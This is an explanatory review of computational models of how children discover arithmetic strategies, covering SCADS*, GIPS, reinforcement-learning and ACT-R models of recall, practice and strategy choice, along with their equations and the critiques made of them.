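In 2005 Siegler and Roberto Araya extended the program to problems of the form *A* + *B* − *B*, such as 18 + 7 − 7. A child can add and then subtract, or can see that the last two numbers cancel and say 18. The extended program, SCADS*, models an experiment by Siegler and Elsbeth Stern on how children find this shortcut.

Siegler and Stern tested 39 German second graders and kept the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. These children solved problems once a week, for eight sessions in all. In four of the sessions, one group received only problems that the shortcut could solve, and the other received an equal mix of these and ordinary problems such as 18 + 7 − 5. Siegler and Stern counted a child as using the shortcut if the child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and reported none. If a child answered just as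 fast but claimed to have added and subtracted, they classed the trial as an "unconscious shortcut", because four seconds was too short for the calculation.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they could report it. On the first unconscious use, their solution times fell to under 3 seconds, from an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before it. In the group that saw only shortcut problems, children used the shortcut unconsciously 80% of the time in the three trials just before their first conscious use, compared with 9% over the whole experiment. In a session a week later, most had gone back to calculating, but over 90% were using the shortcut again by the end.

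SCADS* starts with procedures for adding and subtracting and the rule that any number minus itself is zero. At first it works from left to right without interruption. As in SCADS, practice frees attention, which allows the program to break off a calculation and choose another approach. It first does this after adding *A* and *B*, when its attention moves to the last number and it cancels the two equal numbers. Over later trials it breaks off earlier, until it compares the last two numbers before doing any arithmetic.

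Siegler and Stern identified five strategies in the children's behaviour. SCADS* reproduces all five patterns with only two underlying procedures, calculation and the shortcut. The other three patterns arise from differences in when the shortcut interrupts a calculation and whether the program can report it. This shows that a list can contain more strategies than the mechanism has procedures, which is useful to know when explaining a repertoire.

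The program can report a strategy only when the number of times it has used the strategy, multiplied by the strategy's average duration, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. A calculation that takes 12 seconds is reportable from its first use. A shortcut that takes 3 seconds reaches only 9 after three uses and becomes reportable on the fourth. The shortcut is unconscious at first because it is both new and fast.

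The program must also learn when the shortcut applies. It tracks features of each problem, including irrelevant ones such as the colour of the type, and compares how often a strategy does unusually well with and without each feature. If the difference stays large over several trials, the feature begins to affect the program's choices. In this way, the program learns to favour the shortcut when the last two numbers are equal.

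Siegler and Araya ran SCADS* fifty times with randomly varied settings, so that each run stood for a different child. The program discovered the shortcut in every run and the unconscious version in 81% of runs. On the three trials before the first conscious use, it used the unconscious shortcut 60% of the time, compared with 7% overall. The conscious shortcut came first in 30% of runs, more often than it did among the children.

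Siegler lists nine findings that a model of the experiment should reproduce, and SCADS* reproduced all nine. But he and Araya designed it to do so, adding six mechanisms to SCADS. One of these is a forgetting process that makes the shortcut less likely after a week's gap, so the program's drop in shortcut use between sessions is weak evidence for the model. The prediction that late interruptions come before early ones is stronger evidence, because it follows from the way attention becomes free during a calculation.

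### How much of the discovery did the modellers supply?

Turning count-all into min takes only two deletions and a change of order. SCADS comes with one heuristic for deleting and another for ordering, as well as a goal sketch that rejects proposals which would not add both numbers, so it is not surprising that the program arrives at min. Hansen and colleagues object to the goal sketch in particular. A child would need to know a good deal about addition to judge whether an unfamiliar procedure is valid, and SCADS has that knowledge from the start, with no account of how a child who is still learning to add could have acquired it.

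Siegler argues that children do have such knowledge. He and Crowley found in 1994 that five-year-olds can evaluate both familiar and new addition strategies. Children who had not yet discovered min still rated it above an invalid method when they saw someone use it. Baroody, Tiilikainen and Tai (2006) tested the idea further with 20 kindergartners in *The application and development of an addition goal sketch*. If children have a goal sketch, they should recognise counting on as correct even when they do not use it themselves. The results did not support this prediction. The two findings are compatible if children can tell which of two methods is better without being sure that either is right. SCADS, however, depends on judging a single proposed strategy, so the kindergartners' difficulty counts against it, although the sample was small.

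Giles, Perfors and Mollica, in *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, go further and argue that children's discoveries show no evidence of metacognition, since children often have little insight into their own strategies. They add that a program which edits its strategies has no clear reason to wait for more practice. These criticisms are less damaging. SCADS* edits and filters a strategy before it can report using that strategy, so the editing need not be conscious. Practice matters in SCADS because it frees the attention that editing requires and provides the results that show which order works better.

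The heuristics are also easier to defend than the goal sketch. Neither is specific to addition, and Siegler and Araya could reuse the deletion of redundant steps for their subtraction problems, but the filter needed a new rule that a strategy must use each number exactly once. The objection is therefore largely right about where the min strategy comes from, because Shrager and Siegler supplied the means of constructing it and the standard for accepting it. It is weaker against the program's account of when discovery happens and how the new strategy spreads, which depends on practice and on competition with the old strategies.

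### Discovery without a goal sketch

Other programs reach min without a goal sketch, which is a stronger reason to doubt it. Jones and VanLehn's program, GIPS, starts with 16 small actions that together carry out count-all, and with no principles of addition. For each action, it learns which features of the situation go with success. To decide whether to attempt an action, it takes the prior odds that the action will work and multiplies them by a number for each expected feature, which depends on whether that feature is present or absent. It attempts the action if the result exceeds 1.

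At first, GIPS ends the count on the left hand only when the spoken count matches the number it is representing. It learns that the number of raised fingers always matches too, tries relying on the fingers alone, and succeeds. It then drops the requirement about the spoken count, and as a side effect it no longer starts again from one on the right hand, which gives the shortcut sum strategy. Later it tries ending the left-hand count before raising any fingers. This also works, so it begins counting from the number itself. Errors made with the smaller number on the left lead it to put the larger number there, which gives the min strategy.

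GIPS avoids invalid strategies because it receives feedback. Jones and VanLehn point out that the children also received feedback, and conclude that an innate understanding of addition isn't needed to explain the children's success. But the children learned only whether their final answers were right, while GIPS's user tells it whether each attempted action has worked. The user therefore supplies some of the knowledge that SCADS has in its filter. Jones and VanLehn also built in the errors from which GIPS learns to put the larger number first.

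Hansen and colleagues rely instead on what children have learned before they start to add. Their program uses reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. Its actor chooses actions, such as raising a finger while saying the next number, and its critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. After each action, the program computes an error, *r* + *V*(new) − *V*(old), where *r* is the reward received and *V* is the critic's prediction. A positive error means the action turned out better than predicted, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat it in that situation.

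The program begins with count-all and a weak habit of continuing to count. Occasionally this habit makes it count on past the first number instead of starting again from one, and it stops at a total it recognises, which produces the shortcut sum. It reaches min by remembering the result of counting out the first number instead of doing the counting. It comes to prefer starting with the larger number because that brings the reward sooner.

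Across 100 trials of each sum, the program made errors 13.4% of the time, compared with 15% for the children, and it did not count the same number twice. This is direct evidence that a learner can avoid bad strategies without a filter, provided it explores close to what it already does well. However, Hansen and colleagues used only the ten sums with totals up to 5, gave the program no challenge problems, and had it learn separately for each sum which actions to choose. They also supplied the initial strategy, the habit of counting on, and the smaller counting tasks that the program assembles into new strategies.

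Giles and colleagues propose teaching as the missing constraint. Their model covers every procedure that it can build from counting, comparing two numbers and if-then choices. It gives each one a probability proportional to its simplicity multiplied by its performance, meaning its speed and accuracy. Without teaching, the model starts by counting on from the first number, because that procedure is simplest, and then moves to min, skipping both count-all and the shortcut sum.

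The order changes when the model starts with a teaching phase, in which it scores procedures by how closely they match the response times of a teacher who uses count-all. When practice begins, the shortcut sum does well because it is faster than count-all but still fits much of what the teacher did. The model then moves to counting on from the first number, and finally to min. In the accompanying paper, *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica report the same sequence whether the model is under pressure to be fast or to be accurate. The teacher's example therefore has a role in this model that it does not have in SCADS. But only one child in the Siegler and Jenkins study counted on from the first number, and only after discovering min, so the model has the same difficulty as HPM.

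Closer observation of children using the shortcut sum could help decide between SCADS and the reinforcement-learning model. In SCADS, a child who counts from 1 to 9 for 3 + 6 keeps track of how much of the 6 remains. In Hansen and colleagues' model, the child keeps counting out of habit until a number seems right. Both models imply more errors when the second number is large, but only Hansen and colleagues' model implies that children who have just started to use the shortcut sum should sometimes count past the correct answer. Siegler and Jenkins did see children count too far, but they did not report how often.

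## A simulated lifetime of arithmetic in ACT-R

Siegler and Shrager designed their programs around children's arithmetic, but Christian Lebiere modelled arithmetic inside Anderson's ACT-R, so his model had to remember 3 + 4 using the same equations ACT-R uses for every other kind of fact. According to Davies, the reasoning is that people did not evolve to do arithmetic, so they must learn it with mechanisms that also serve other purposes.

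Lebiere presented the model in a 1998 doctoral thesis and a 1999 article. *The dynamics of cognition* (Lebiere, 1999) reports that one simulated lifetime of practice accounts for the central findings about how people do arithmetic. The model has a smaller repertoire than SCADS. It recalls answers, counts, or applies a rule for zero, and it never invents a method. Its strength is its treatment of memory, in which a few equations account for practice, forgetting, and confusion between similar facts.

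### When a fact can be recalled

An addition chunk such as 3 + 4 = 7 has slots for the two numbers, the operator and the result. Anderson and Schunn (2000), in *Implications of the ACT-R Learning Theory*, set out how ACT-R computes its activation. The part that comes from practice is the base level:

*Bᵢ* = ln Σ *tⱼ*⁻ᵈ

Here *i* is the chunk, *tⱼ* is the time since the *j*-th encounter with it, *d* is the rate of forgetting and ln is the natural logarithm. Modellers usually set *d* to 0.5, so an encounter 100 days ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as one a day ago. ACT-R uses this equation to measure how available the stored fact is. Schunn and colleagues used the same sum, without the logarithm, to measure how familiar a problem looks.

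The current problem adds to the base level through spreading activation:

*Aᵢ* = *Bᵢ* + Σ *Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ*

*Aᵢ* is the total activation of chunk *i*, *Wⱼ* is the attention on element *j* of the problem, and *Sⱼᵢ* is the strength of association from that element to the chunk. The attention weights add up to 1, so someone who attends equally to the 3 and the 4 gives each a weight of 0.5, and attending to more elements would not increase the total attention.

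This help is small in arithmetic. The number 3 is an addend in 19 of the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, so seeing it does little to identify any one of them. Anderson and Schunn conclude that people can master addition facts only by practising them until the base level is high enough, and that this is why the facts are so hard to learn.

People also recall the wrong fact, such as 4 + 2 = 6 when the problem is 4 + 3. ACT-R allows for this with partial matching, in which a chunk can answer a request that it does not fit exactly, at a cost:

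*Mᵢ* = *Aᵢ* − *D* Σ (1 − *simₖ*)

*Mᵢ* is the chunk's match score, *D* is the size of the penalty, and *simₖ* is the similarity between what the request specifies in slot *k* and what the chunk contains there. Identical numbers have a similarity of 1 and incur no penalty. Lebiere made close numbers more similar than distant ones, so when the request is for 4 + 3, the chunk 4 + 2 = 6 is penalized less than 4 + 9 = 13 and is more likely to be retrieved by mistake.

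The match score then determines the chance of recall. Anderson and Schunn's version also includes the strength of the production rule that makes the request. Without that term, and with their constants written as a threshold and a noise level, the equation is:

probability of recall = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*Mᵢ* − *τ*)/*s*))

The threshold *τ* is the score at which recall succeeds half the time, and *s* measures how much activation varies randomly from moment to moment. For a chunk that fits the request exactly, *Mᵢ* equals *Aᵢ*. When several chunks compete, the chance of retrieving chunk *i* is e^(*Mᵢ*/*t*) / Σ e^(*Mⱼ*/*t*), where *t* measures the same noise as *s* and is about 1.41 times as large.

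The threshold and partial matching predate Lebiere's model of arithmetic. *Error Modeling in the ACT-R Production System* (Lebière, Anderson and Reder, 1994) added both to ACT-R to explain the mistakes people make when they solve simple algebra problems while holding a string of digits in mind. The threshold produced failures to recall, and partial matching produced wrong answers.

### From a count to a memory

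Given 4 + 3, the program goes through these steps:

1. It sets up a goal, which is a chunk with 4, + and 3 filled in and the result left blank.
2. A production rule asks memory for a fact that matches. The addition chunks compete, each with its activation reduced for any mismatch and varied by noise.
3. If the winner passes the threshold, the program copies its result into the goal.
4. If no chunk passes, the counting rules take over. They start one count at 0 and another at 4, and advance both by recalling which number comes next. When the first count reaches 3, the second has reached 7.
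5. The program states the result and closes the goal. The completed goal becomes a new chunk, 4 + 3 = 7, or strengthens that chunk if memory already contains it.

As in the earlier programs, counting out a sum builds up a memory of the answer, which the program can later recall instead of counting. The psychologist Gordon Logan's theory of skill includes the same idea. A single count creates the chunk, but its activation is usually too low for recall, so the program has to count out the same sum many times before it can recall the answer reliably.

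A child can also get the chunk by reading 4 + 3 = 7 in a table. In ACT-R, a fact is equally memorable whether the learner reads it or works it out. According to Anderson and Schunn, reading is quicker and avoids miscalculation, while working the answer out gives practice in the backup strategy.

The program can make mistakes in three ways. It can recall a true fact that belongs to another problem, slip while recalling which number comes next in a count, or recall a false fact such as 2 + 1 = 4, which it stored after an earlier slip.

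Lebiere's program also tries to recall an answer before it counts, so Reder's evidence that people often choose a strategy beforehand applies to it as well. ACT-R uses a separate quantity, utility, to learn which production rules to prefer, but in this model activation alone is enough to produce the shift from counting to recall.

### What a quarter of the practice does

Suppose the noise *s* is 0.25 and a well-practised fact has an activation 0.5 above the threshold. Dividing 0.5 by 0.25 gives 2, and 1 / (1 + e⁻²) is 0.88, so the program recalls the fact 88% of the time.

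If the learner has met another fact a quarter as often, with the encounters spread over time in the same way, the sum inside that fact's base level is a quarter as large. Its activation is therefore lower by ln 4, or 1.39, which puts it 0.89 below the threshold. The program recalls this fact about 3% of the time and counts on nearly all the other occasions.

The effect is so large because the odds of recall are proportional to a power of the sum inside the base level. The exponent is 1/*s*, where *s* is the noise parameter, and it equals 4 here, so cutting practice to a quarter divides the odds by 4⁴, or 256. For the same reason, the odds of failing to recall a fact decrease as a power of the amount of practice. Davies notes that this differs from an earlier model by the psychologist Mark Ashcraft, in which errors decrease exponentially.

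The gap narrows as the learner gets older. If practice continues at a steady rate and *d* is 0.5, the sum inside the base level grows with the square root of the time since practice began. The two facts in the example, starting from their values after one year, would then develop as follows, leaving aside competition from other facts:

| Years of practice | Common fact recalled | Fact met a quarter as often recalled |
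|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 3% |
| 5 | 99% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99% | 74% |
| 20 | over 99% | 92% |

The rarer fact takes 16 years to reach the activation that the common one has after one year. During most of that time, the learner recalls the common fact and often counts to work out the rarer one. This mixture of strategies lasts for years, even though no equation or production rule sets its duration.

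Anderson and Schunn give recall time as *F* e^(−*bA*), where *F* and *b* are constants, if the strength of the production rule is again left out. With *b* equal to 1, a fact with a quarter of the practice takes four times as long to recall. Counting should take longer on larger sums, but people are also slower on them when they recall the answer, which has long been a puzzle. In ACT-R, recall is slower on larger sums because they have had less practice.

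### Twenty years of sums

In the thesis, Lebiere began by simulating different findings separately. Davies describes several of these simulations, and the table lists what each explained and its shortcomings.

| Finding | Explanation in the model | Limits of the match |
|---|---|---|
| People are slower and less accurate on larger sums | Larger sums come up less often | Depends on the frequencies supplied |
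| Sums with a zero do not get harder as the other number grows | A special rule handles zero | Lebiere wrote the rule for this purpose |
| Ties such as 4 + 4 are fast | The repeated number gives the fact extra activation | Ties later caused trouble in the lifetime simulation |
| Young children's accuracy varies across sums of numbers from 0 to 5 | Recall, with confusion between similar facts | Very close, but without a statistical test |
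| Pupils get faster with each grade, and large sums catch up somewhat | Activation rises with practice | Too much improvement on large sums |
| Multiplying by 5 is easy | The answers always end in 0 or 5 | The model misses the advantage of even numbers |

That simulation improved too much on large sums, probably because it used only recall. Real pupils still count out some large sums, which takes longer.

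Lebiere saw a more general weakness in this approach. To simulate fourth graders, the modeller must make extra assumptions about what they already know. The modeller can also adjust the settings for each finding, and may never discover whether the explanations are compatible. Lebiere instead used a single simulation that started learning in childhood and kept the same settings throughout.

According to Davies, the lifetime simulation covered 20 years at about 2,000 additions and 2,000 multiplications a year, or one problem every two hours on average. The computer took about an hour and a half to run all 80,000 problems. The smallest sum, 0 + 0, came up four times as often as the largest, 9 + 9, a ratio based on Hamann and Ashcraft's 1986 work. If the frequencies of the other sums were spread evenly between those two, 9 + 9 came up about eight times a year and 0 + 0 about 32 times.

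The program kept everything it learned from one age to the next. Its fourth-grade errors could therefore include false facts stored in first grade, and its speed as an adult depended on thousands of earlier trials. This is a stricter test than fitting each age separately, because a setting that improves the match for children also changes the program's performance as an adult.

Lebiere attributes the results to the statistics of the problems and to ACT-R's Bayesian learning mechanisms, which adjust each fact's activation to reflect how likely the fact is to be useful. Davies writes in an unfinished summary that the learning of "sub-symbolic" parameters, which include activations, was switched off during the run, which casts some doubt on this explanation. But activations must have changed for practice to make facts easier to recall, so Davies may mean only some of the numerical quantities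 that ACT-R can learn.

Lebiere supplied the procedures in this simulation. Davies lists ten production rules, five for recall and five for counting, including special rules for zero and ties. The simulation derived which sums the learner would recall at each age, how quickly, and with what errors. The main advance over Siegler's models is that forgetting and confusion between facts follow from a theory of memory that psychologists had tested on other tasks.

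### Sums the model got wrong

Running everything together exposed errors that separate simulations could have hidden. One concerned near-ties, sums of two almost equal numbers, such as 6 + 7. Confusing 6 + 7 with 7 + 6 does no harm in the model, because both facts have the answer 13. Suppose a fact's activation falls by 0.5 for each unit by which its numbers differ from those in the problem. When the problem is 6 + 7, the activation of 7 + 6 falls by 1.0, because both numbers are off by one. When the problem is 2 + 9, the activation of 9 + 2 falls by 7.0, because both are off by seven. The reversed fact can therefore help with 6 + 7 but hardly ever with 2 + 9.

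The model should therefore make fewer errors on near-ties, and more as the two numbers get further apart, but people do not show this pattern. The wrong prediction follows from partial matching with numbers that resemble their neighbours. Lebiere could not simply remove this assumption, because it also let the model make mistakes like those of young children. Davies reports no specific fix.

The program had a related problem with sums such as 1 + 8, which it often answered with 8 by recalling 1 + 7 = 8. The 8 in the question activated every chunk that contained an 8, including chunks where it was the answer. The error was most common in the corners of the addition table, where one number is small, the other is large, and the reversed fact is too different to help. People do not make this error unusually often on those sums.

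Lebiere solved this by changing which associations the program strengthens when it completes a goal. When the program starts on 1 + 7, the goal contains only 1, + and 7, because the result is still blank. Under the revised rule, finishing the sum strengthens the associations from those elements to the fact, but not the association from 8. An 8 in a later question then contributes less to retrieving 1 + 7 = 8. The change is reasonable because a learner who wants to know 1 + 7 needs to get from the question to the answer, not the reverse.

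Counting caused a similar difficulty. To count out 4 + 3, the program recalls that 1 follows 0 and that 5 follows 4. At first, this strengthened the associations between the problem and those counting facts, which don't help in recalling the sum. Lebiere moved each step of the count into a temporary subgoal, so that recalling a counting fact strengthened its association with the subgoal instead of the problem.

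The program also handled ties badly in the lifetime run, despite the extra activation they receive. Lebiere then had the program recode ties, so that 4 + 4 became "4 + double" before it looked up the answer. Davies mentions some evidence that people process ties more deeply than other sums, which gives this change independent support. But the change applies to only one class of problems, and Lebiere added it after the general mechanism had failed on them.

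### How mistakes can take over

The program strengthens whatever answer it reaches, so each answer affects the next. Lebiere formally analyzed the simulation as a dynamical system, one whose present state determines how it will change. He found that what the program finally learns depends fundamentally on some of ACT-R's settings.

A simplified case shows how noise can have this effect. Suppose memory contains one right and one wrong answer to a sum, both match the question equally well, and nobody corrects the learner. If the learner has given the right answer *r* times and the wrong one *w* times over the same period, then under the equations, the odds of recalling the right one are (*r*/*w*)^(1/*t*). The next table shows the chance of a right answer after 20 attempts, for three levels of the noise *t*.

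| Noise *t* | After 14 right and 6 wrong | After 6 right and 14 wrong | With continued practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 92% | 8% | One answer takes over, usually the early leader |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | The balance settles at a level that depends on early chance |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | The two answers drift towards equality |

In the top row, where the noise *s* is 0.25, a learner who counted correctly on 14 of the first 20 attempts will recall the right answer 92% of the time, so memory becomes more accurate than the counting that produced it. But a learner who was right only six times will become even less accurate. Low noise magnifies an early lead, whether the leading answer is right or wrong. High noise prevents a wrong answer from dominating recall, but also prevents the learner from becoming reliable.

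The middle row corresponds to the 1984 program, which relied on its two-to-one learning rule to favour right answers. In the simplified ACT-R case, low noise helps favour them if the right answer is already stronger than the wrong ones when recall begins.

Forgetting lets a learner recover from a bad start, but slowly. Suppose the 6 right and 14 wrong answers all date from a year ago, and the learner worked out the correct answer yesterday. With *d* at 0.5, each old answer now contributes about 0.05 to the total inside its fact's base level, while yesterday's contributes 1. The right answer leads by 1.31 to 0.73. After 100 more days without practice, yesterday's answer contributes only 0.10, and the wrong answer leads again, by 0.65 to 0.38. The learner therefore needs to repeat the correction to keep the right answer ahead.

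Anderson and Schunn similarly conclude that pupils must have access to the correct answers while they practise, or they may practise the wrong facts. They think memory aids speed up only the early stages of learning and make little difference to what people retain over a lifetime.

### Settings that fit best and work best

Lebiere also varied the simulation's settings to see how much the results depended on them. The values that best matched human data also made the program perform best. Davies reports that the best noise value was 0.25, which produced the fastest and most accurate recall and is close to the standard value in ACT-R models.

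The recall equation suggests why a moderate noise value might do well. If noise fell from 0.25 to 0.1, the learner would almost always recall a fact 0.5 above the threshold, but would recall one 0.25 below it only 8% of the time, down from 27%, and so would have to count more often. If noise rose to 0.5, the learner would recall the weaker fact 38% of the time, but recall of the stronger one would drop from 88% to 73%, and the learner would mix up neighbouring facts more often.

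Lebiere connects the result with the idea that human thinking is adapted to its environment. The "R" in ACT-R, which stands for "rational", refers to this idea. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) explains that Anderson assumed basic processes such as memory retrieval are close to optimal for the tasks people commonly face, because this greatly reduces the number of mechanisms theorists have to consider. If this assumption is right, a modeller could choose a setting by working out what performs best, without looking at the human data.

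The agreement between fit and performance is encouraging but weaker evidence than it may seem, because some overlap between the best-fitting and best-performing values was likely from the start. Adults do simple arithmetic quickly and make few errors, so settings that make the program slow or inaccurate will fit them badly. Children's data are more informative, since a program that matches children has to make their mistakes. If the model had fitted children's errors at one value and performed best at a very different one, that would have been a real problem for the theory.

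### Too many free parameters?

Critics of ACT-R complain that it has too many adjustable parameters, and that with enough of them a modeller can match almost any data. For arithmetic, the parameters include at least the rate of forgetting, the noise, the threshold, the mismatch penalty, the similarities between numbers and the constants that convert activation into time.

According to Davies, Lebiere replies that ACT-R researchers have worked together to restrict these values, so that the rate of forgetting is now essentially fixed and the range for noise is narrower. Lebiere also finds the complaint ironic when it comes from people who build connectionist models (networks of simple units, like the one Rahman and Shrager used), because such models consist entirely of adjustable numbers.

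The remark about networks is not convincing. Training sets most of the numbers in a network, just as practice sets the activations in ACT-R, and the modeller chooses neither directly. A fair comparison would count only what each modeller can choose. Even if that count were higher for networks, it would not reduce the number of parameters in ACT-R.

The argument from shared values is much better. It matters because, in the equations, noise and problem frequency can substitute for each other. The gap between a common and a rare fact depends on the logarithm of the frequency ratio divided by *s*, so a ratio of 2 to 1 with noise of 0.125 would produce the same gap as a ratio of 4 to 1 with noise of 0.25. Data on which sums people recall could not distinguish these cases. Lebiere could distinguish them because the frequency ratio came from outside the model and the noise level agreed with ACT-R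 models of other tasks.

The total amount of practice is less constrained. One of Lebiere's earlier simulations assumed 500,000 problems at about 100 a day, roughly nine times the daily rate in the lifetime simulation. Nine times as much practice adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the base level of every fact, but raising the threshold by the same amount exactly cancels the effect on recall. Changing the constant *F* does the same for response times. A good match is therefore weak evidence that children do 2,000 additions a year, and simulating so many years is less impressive as evidence than using the same settings for all of them.

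Lebiere used one group of settings for the whole simulated lifetime, which is a serious answer to the charge of adjusting numbers for each result. But he also made choices that this charge does not cover, because they are not numbers. When the program failed on ties, on 1 + 8 and on counting, he changed how it represented a problem, which associations it strengthened and how it divided a task into goals. These changes gave him as much freedom as a new parameter would have, and the zero rule was a choice of the same kind. The near-tie error counts in the model's favour here, because a wrong prediction that follows from the memory equations shows that the settings and rules were not flexible enough to fit everything.

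## Learned preferences and new rules in ACT-R

Lebiere's program learned many facts, but not which of its methods worked better. It tried to recall each sum before counting, from the first day of practice to the last. ACT-R can also learn about its production rules. It tracks how well each rule has worked, learns to prefer some rules over others when several match the same situation, and can merge old rules into new ones. If each strategy begins with its own rule, learned preferences change how often a model uses each strategy, and merging can add a strategy that the modeller did not write.

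Preferences are hard to study in arithmetic, because someone who counts out 3 + 4 is also learning that the answer is 7. In *Making Heads or Tails out of Selecting Problem-Solving Strategies*, Lovett and Anderson (1995) used a puzzle with no answers to memorise.

### Two ways to build a stick

In the building sticks task, the solver has to match the length of a target stick on a screen by adding and subtracting building sticks. Suppose the target is 13 units long and the building sticks are 3, 7 and 18. The undershoot strategy starts with a stick that is too short and adds to it (7 + 3 + 3 = 13). The overshoot strategy starts with a stick that is too long, here the 18, and subtracts from it, which fails because no combination of 3s and 7s adds up to 5. Participants saw only bars, without numbers, so they could not do this arithmetic in advance.

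Lovett and Anderson gave 90 such problems to 68 students. They designed the problems so that both strategies looked equally promising, and made three versions of each, whose building sticks differed by only a pixel or two. Undershoot solved one version, overshoot solved another, and neither solved the third. The computer switched between versions to control how often each strategy worked, and no participant noticed.

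The better strategy worked on 80% of problems and the worse one on 20% for some participants, while for others the rates were 60% and 40%. Lovett and Anderson also varied what happened when a participant's first choice failed. In the complementary conditions the other strategy always worked, while in the noncomplementary conditions it worked only at its usual rate, so some problems had no solution. With rates of 80% and 20%, for example, a participant in a noncomplementary condition who started with the better strategy would solve 80% of problems with it and another 4% with the worse one, and could not solve the remaining 16%.

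By the second half of the experiment, participants in the complementary conditions started with the better strategy about as often as it succeeded, on roughly 80% or 60% of problems depending on the condition. Psychologists call this probability matching, and had often found it when people guess which of two events will happen next. It is less successful than always starting with the better strategy. If that strategy works on 80% of problems, someone who starts with it 80% of the time will be right first time on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of problems, compared with 80% for someone who always starts with it.

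In the noncomplementary conditions, the solutions that participants obtained depended on which strategy they tried first. Lovett and Anderson therefore used Herrnstein's matching law, which predicts that people's choices will be in the same ratio as the successes they experience. If *a* is the share of problems on which someone starts with the better strategy, the prediction for the 80/20 condition is:

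*a* / (1 − *a*) = (0.80*a* + 0.64(1 − *a*)) / (0.04*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*))

The 0.64 is the chance that the worse strategy fails and the better one then succeeds (0.8 × 0.8). Solving the equation gives *a* = 0.94, and the corresponding value for the 60/40 condition is 0.69. Both groups came close to these figures.

The averages hid large differences between participants. In the complementary 80/20 condition, three participants (18%) chose the better strategy on at least 43 of the last 45 problems. Someone who was matching would do this with probability 0.003. One participant did it in the complementary 60/40 condition, where the same probability was about 1 in 20 million. Most participants favoured the better strategy more strongly than the matching law would predict from their own experience of success.

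### Estimating success from experience

Lovett and Anderson's ACT-R model has one production rule for each strategy. It estimates the chance that a strategy will succeed as:

*P* = (*α* + *s*) / (*α* + *β* + *s* + *f*)

Here *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures so far, while *α* and *β* represent the solver's prior expectations and act like earlier successes and failures. If *α* and *β* are both 1, a strategy with 8 successes and 2 failures gets an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75, and one with 2 successes and 8 failures gets 3/12, or 0.25. Because of the prior, the estimate after a single success is 2/3 instead of 1. Larger values of *α* and *β* make learning slower. With both at 10, the estimates for the same two strategies would be only 0.60 and 0.40.

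The model adds random noise to each estimate and chooses the strategy with the higher result. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, give a convenient formula for a choice of this kind between two strategies that cost the same:

probability of choosing strategy 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*P*₁ − *P*₂)*G*/*t*))

*G* is the value of reaching the goal and *t* is the amount of noise. Anderson and colleagues obtained a *G*/*t* of 2.25 by fitting it to an older experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. With that value, a solver whose estimated success rates for two strategies are 0.75 and 0.25 chooses the better strategy about 75% of the time. The next table shows the choices of a solver whose estimates have settled at the true success rates.

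| *G*/*t* | Success rates 60/40 | Success rates 80/20 | Success rates 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 61% | 79% | 86% |
| 5 | 73% | 95% | 98% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

The top row looks like probability matching, although the formula contains no rule for matching. A moderate amount of noise happens to make the solver choose strategies roughly in proportion to their success. With much less noise, as in the bottom row, a solver chooses one strategy almost exclusively. A group can therefore match on average even if some of its members do not.

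However, the formula does not explain why one person would have less noise than another. Lovett and Anderson gave everyone the same noise and the same prior, so their model could distinguish participants only by their histories of success and failure. When they grouped choices by the model's predicted probability, the fit was almost perfect (*r*² = 0.99). When they compared individuals over the last 45 problems, the model explained 66% of the variance, only a little more than the 60% explained by the matching law. The model did not consistently overestimate or underestimate how often individuals used the better strategy. Lovett and Anderson suggested that people also differ in how much they learn from each trial and in how much they value experimenting. The experiment is strong evidence that people learn strategies' success rates, but it leaves much unexplained about how each person uses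 those rates to choose.

### Adding costs and rewards

One strategy can be better than another even when both succeed equally often. Wu and Anderson (1992), in *A Rational Theory of Cognitive Strategy Selection and Change*, studied programmers who could write a repeating procedure with either of two Pascal commands. Both commands could produce a working program, but for a given problem one usually gave a neater result. About 80% of the programmers varied their choice to suit the problem, while the rest always used the same command. Programmers took longer when Wu and Anderson made them use the less suitable command.

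ACT-R combines success and cost in a rule's utility:

*U* = *PG* − *C*

*C* is the expected cost of reaching the goal, usually measured in time. Suppose counting gives the right answer 95% of the time and takes six seconds, while recall is right 70% of the time and takes one second. If a right answer is worth 20 seconds of effort, both strategies have a utility of 13. If it is worth 40 seconds, counting has a utility of 32 and recall 27. A child might therefore count more in a test than in a game without having learned anything new about either strategy.

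Later versions of ACT-R update utility directly whenever the model receives a reward. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of course notes, gives the equation:

new *U* = *U* + *a*(*R* − Δ*t* − *U*)

*R* is the reward, Δ*t* is the time since the model selected the rule, and *a* is the learning rate. According to *Utility Learning* (2020), a page of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, the default learning rate is 0.2, and rules that the model used earlier also get credit for the reward, but they get less the longer ago it used them.

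If a rule starts with a utility of 0 and receives a reward of 10 two seconds later, its utility rises by a fifth of 8, to 1.6. A second such reward raises it to 2.88, and further rewards bring it closer to 8. If the rule receives the reward on only 80% of trials and nothing on the others, its utility fluctuates around 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. The earlier equation gives the same value if *P* is 0.8, *G* is 10 and *C* is 2.

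The two versions differ more when circumstances change. Suppose a strategy has succeeded on 80 of 100 trials and its success rate then drops to 20%. With simple counts and a small prior, the estimate takes about 100 more trials to fall to 0.5, because the old successes still count in full. Under the later equation, utility moves halfway to its new level in about three trials on average. Because learning is this quick, a short run of luck can also change the preference, so a model can keep mixing its strategies long after it has learned how good they are.

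### Merging two rules into one

Utility can change how often a model uses a rule but cannot create new rules. ACT-R creates them through production compilation, which combines two rules that have acted in succession into a single rule with the effect of both. If the first rule retrieved a fact that the second used, the new rule contains that fact and does not need to retrieve it.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with someone who has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla":

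| | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | A test word is on the screen | Retrieve the answer that goes with it |
| Second rule | Memory has returned an answer | Type that answer |
| Compiled rule | The test word is "vanilla" | Type 7 |

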